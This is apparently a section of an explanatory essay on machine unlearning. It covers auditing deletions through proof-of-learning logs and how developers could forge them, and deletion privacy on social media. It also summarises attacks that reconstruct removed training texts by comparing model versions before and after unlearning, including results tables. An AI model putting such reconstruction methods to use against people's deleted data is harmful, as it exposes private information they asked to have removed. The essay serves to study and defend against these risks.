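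The argument is about proof, and the contents of the weights still matter. If the model recites the patient's sentence, she will hardly care that other posts could in theory have produced the same weights. Weights can therefore provide good evidence that a removal has failed, but they can't prove that one has succeeded. The definition of exact unlearning already allows for this, because it compares the probabilities of all the results that two procedures might produce. A file of weights is only one of these results and can't show which procedure produced it.

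### Auditing the procedure

The alternative is to check how the developer made the model. An earlier proposal, proof of learning, has developers keep a log of their training, with checkpoints and the batch used at each step. An inspector repeats some of the steps and accepts each one if

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here g(θᵢ, xᵢ) is the inspector's own result from checkpoint θᵢ and batch xᵢ, θᵢ₊₁ is the next checkpoint in the log, and d is the distance between that result and the logged checkpoint. The tolerance ε is needed because different chips round numbers slightly differently.

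Proof of learning was meant to expose people who steal models. A thief has only the finished weights and would have to invent an entire training history. A developer that wants to avoid retraining has the real log, and only has to replace the batches that contained the patient's post with substitutes that stay within the tolerance. Every step then passes inspection, and the log appears to describe a run that never used her post. Thudi and colleagues show that a plausible log therefore isn't enough to prove that data was removed, though they accept that a forged log that passes one method of checking may fail another.

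They therefore set two conditions for a credible claim. The procedure must be one that removes an example's influence, and the developer must give outsiders evidence that it carried out that procedure. For the second condition they suggest verifiable computation, a group of techniques for proving that a program ran as claimed on particular data. As a simpler precaution, the developer could deposit a fingerprint of the training set with an auditor before training, so that it couldn't choose a different list of examples afterwards. The sharded design called SISA would make the auditor's work easier, because only the models trained on the affected shards need retraining.

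Such an audit would be valuable, but it would cover only the run that the developer presents. It wouldn't find an old checkpoint on a forgotten disk, and forgotten disks were Google's difficulty with the Street View data. It also wouldn't detect the blogger's retelling of the patient's story in the new training set unless somebody had searched for it.

### What a deletion gives away

An auditor can learn more by comparing a model before and after a deletion. If the old version easily completes a sentence about a patient and the new one doesn't, the auditor knows the sentence wasn't just easy to guess. But anyone else with both versions can make the same comparison, and the difference points to what the developer removed.

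Users of social media had this problem first. *Forgetting the Forgotten with Lethe* (Minaei, Mondal and colleagues, 2017) describes observers who save copies of a site at different times and look for posts that have disappeared. By 2015, one such service, Politwoops, had archived more than 1.1 million deleted tweets from 10,404 politicians. Another, Uneddit, offered more than 942 million deleted Reddit comments by August 2017. An observer who wants to embarrass somebody can use their deletions to decide which posts to read, instead of reading everything they wrote.

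Those deletions often mean less than observers assume. Minaei, Mondal and Kate surveyed 191 people for *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy* (2022). More than 80% had deleted at least one post, mainly because it was no longer relevant. Yet most believed that a deletion indicates something damaging. They worried more about companies and governments noticing their deletions than about people they knew noticing.

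The 2017 study proposes a defence, also called Lethe but unrelated to the storage engine of that name. The site would temporarily hide ordinary posts at random, so that an observer couldn't tell whether a missing post had been deleted or only hidden. In a simulation based on Twitter data, posts were hidden 5% of the time. An observer who treated a post as deleted after it had been missing for 90 days was right less than 20% of the time. After 180 days, the figure was 35%. Hiding posts 10% of the time lowered that to 20%.

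This makes searching through everyone's deletions a lot of work, but it offers less protection to someone who is being watched closely. LAION did something similar when it removed millions of unrelated entries to hide the links to abuse images. Both methods use other people's harmless material as cover, which makes that material less available.

### Reconstructing what a model has unlearned

Comparing averages from before and after a deletion can reveal it as clearly as missing posts can. Suppose the forum reports that its 20 members have an average of 6 seizures a year, or 120 in total. The patient leaves, and the average for the remaining 19 falls to 5, or 95 in total. Neither average alone would reveal how many seizures she had, but anyone who saw both can calculate that she had 25 a year.

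Bertran and colleagues show that simple models have the same weakness. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of a record by a weight and adding up the results. When a developer removes one record and retrains the model completely, the weights change in a way that satisfies

C · (w_before − w_after) = a · x

where x is the deleted record, C is a table that describes how the features vary together across the training data, and a is a single number. The change in the weights therefore contains the whole record, apart from its scale, which one more known value can settle. Bertran and colleagues recovered deleted records almost perfectly, using both sets of weights and some similar public data. With somewhat larger models trained on small pictures, they produced images that closely resembled the deleted ones.

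Membership inference had done little better than guessing on these models, so before the deletion an outsider could hardly tell whether somebody's record was in the training data. Afterwards, an outsider with both versions of the model could reconstruct the record itself, even though the developer had deleted it properly by retraining from scratch.

Language models are much more complicated, but comparing versions works on them too. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned two small models on texts from three unlearning benchmarks. They then made clean versions by repeating the fine-tuning without a tenth of the texts. Given the first half of each removed text, they measured how often they could recover the second half exactly:

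| Benchmark and model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP, Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The new version revealed almost nothing by itself, so retraining did protect the removed texts from anyone who had only that version. But the old version was already leaking them, and releasing the new version made that leak worse. In two of the six cases, it more than doubled the number of texts recovered. The effect was smaller when the old version had memorised the texts so thoroughly that most of what it retained could be recovered without the new one.

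*TRACE* (2026) reports an attack on approximate unlearning that needs only the model's weights from before and after unlearning, and none of the removed text. In the main tests of six unlearning methods, it recovered between 61% and 96% of the removed texts in full. Storing the unlearned model with fewer digits per weight made no real difference in the one case tested. In another test, an attacker who could see only the two models' output probabilities recovered 55% of the texts, compared with 76% for one who had the weights. Complete retraining protected the texts much better, but the attack still recovered a small fraction of them.

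The patient is in less danger than these results suggest. In both studies, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the texts they later removed. *TRACE* recovered more when the models had been trained on the texts more times, and her post may have appeared only once or twice among trillions of tokens. The attacker also needs the old version, which is easy to get for an open-weight model because anyone may have kept a copy. For a commercial chatbot, the attacker would need stolen weights or detailed probabilities saved before the deletion.

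Developers have good reasons to keep old versions for a while, so a sensible compromise would be to let the auditor compare both versions on the developer's own machines and then destroy the old one by a fixed date. Removing many people's data at once provides only limited protection. Wu and colleagues found that the number of removed texts made little difference. With one of the models in *TRACE*, unlearning 128 texts at a time instead of eight lowered the share recovered from about 94% to between 71% and 74%. Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy, although it reduces accuracy.

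### People who never asked for deletion

The patient might accept some risk to her own data to have them removed, but her deletion can also put other forum members' data at risk, and they haven't made that choice. The median age that revealed other members' ages is a weak example, because an exact median offers little privacy even when nobody deletes anything. The proof in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* is stronger, because it uses a statistic that the forum could publish safely if there were no deletions.

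Suppose each town has at most one real member, and the forum publishes a deliberately odd statistic, roughly how many towns have a membership that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. An attacker registers three fake members in every town. Each town now has three members, or four if a real member lives there, so the remainder is 0 or 1 and no town is counted. If the attacker then deletes two of the fake members in one town, one or two members remain, and the town is counted only if one of them is real.

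If the forum publishes the number only once, it can protect its members by adding a little random noise, which hides any single town. But each round of deletions forces it to publish again, and the attacker can cancel out the noise by asking about many different groups of towns, then work out where nearly all the real members live. This simple version of the attack needs far more fake members than real ones, but the paper's full theorem reduces the number of fake members to a tiny one. No forum would publish such a statistic, and the proof doesn't show that language models leak in this way.

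The paper proposes a requirement that protects the people whose data remains, rather than requiring a system to match perfect retraining. Someone who sees the first result and then requests deletions should learn nothing about the remaining people beyond what the first result and the deleted values already revealed. An exact sum meets this requirement because subtracting a known value reveals nothing new about anyone else. A public message board where people can remove their own posts also meets it.

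*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) treats deletion and privacy as separate requirements that a system should meet together. The deletion requirement is that if two histories of additions and removals leave the same data, the system's later answers must follow the same probabilities. The privacy requirement is that the whole series of answers, before and after every deletion, must reveal very little about any single addition or removal. Retraining meets the deletion requirement but does not help meet the privacy requirement.

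For sums, histograms and some ways of grouping similar records, they show that a system can meet both conditions with roughly the same error as privacy alone would require. For other tasks, meeting both conditions adds error. If the forum wanted to publish how many different drugs its members take, a method that only had to protect privacy could be quite accurate when the data are simple. A method that also had to handle deletions properly would have a large error even then. None of these methods applies to language models.
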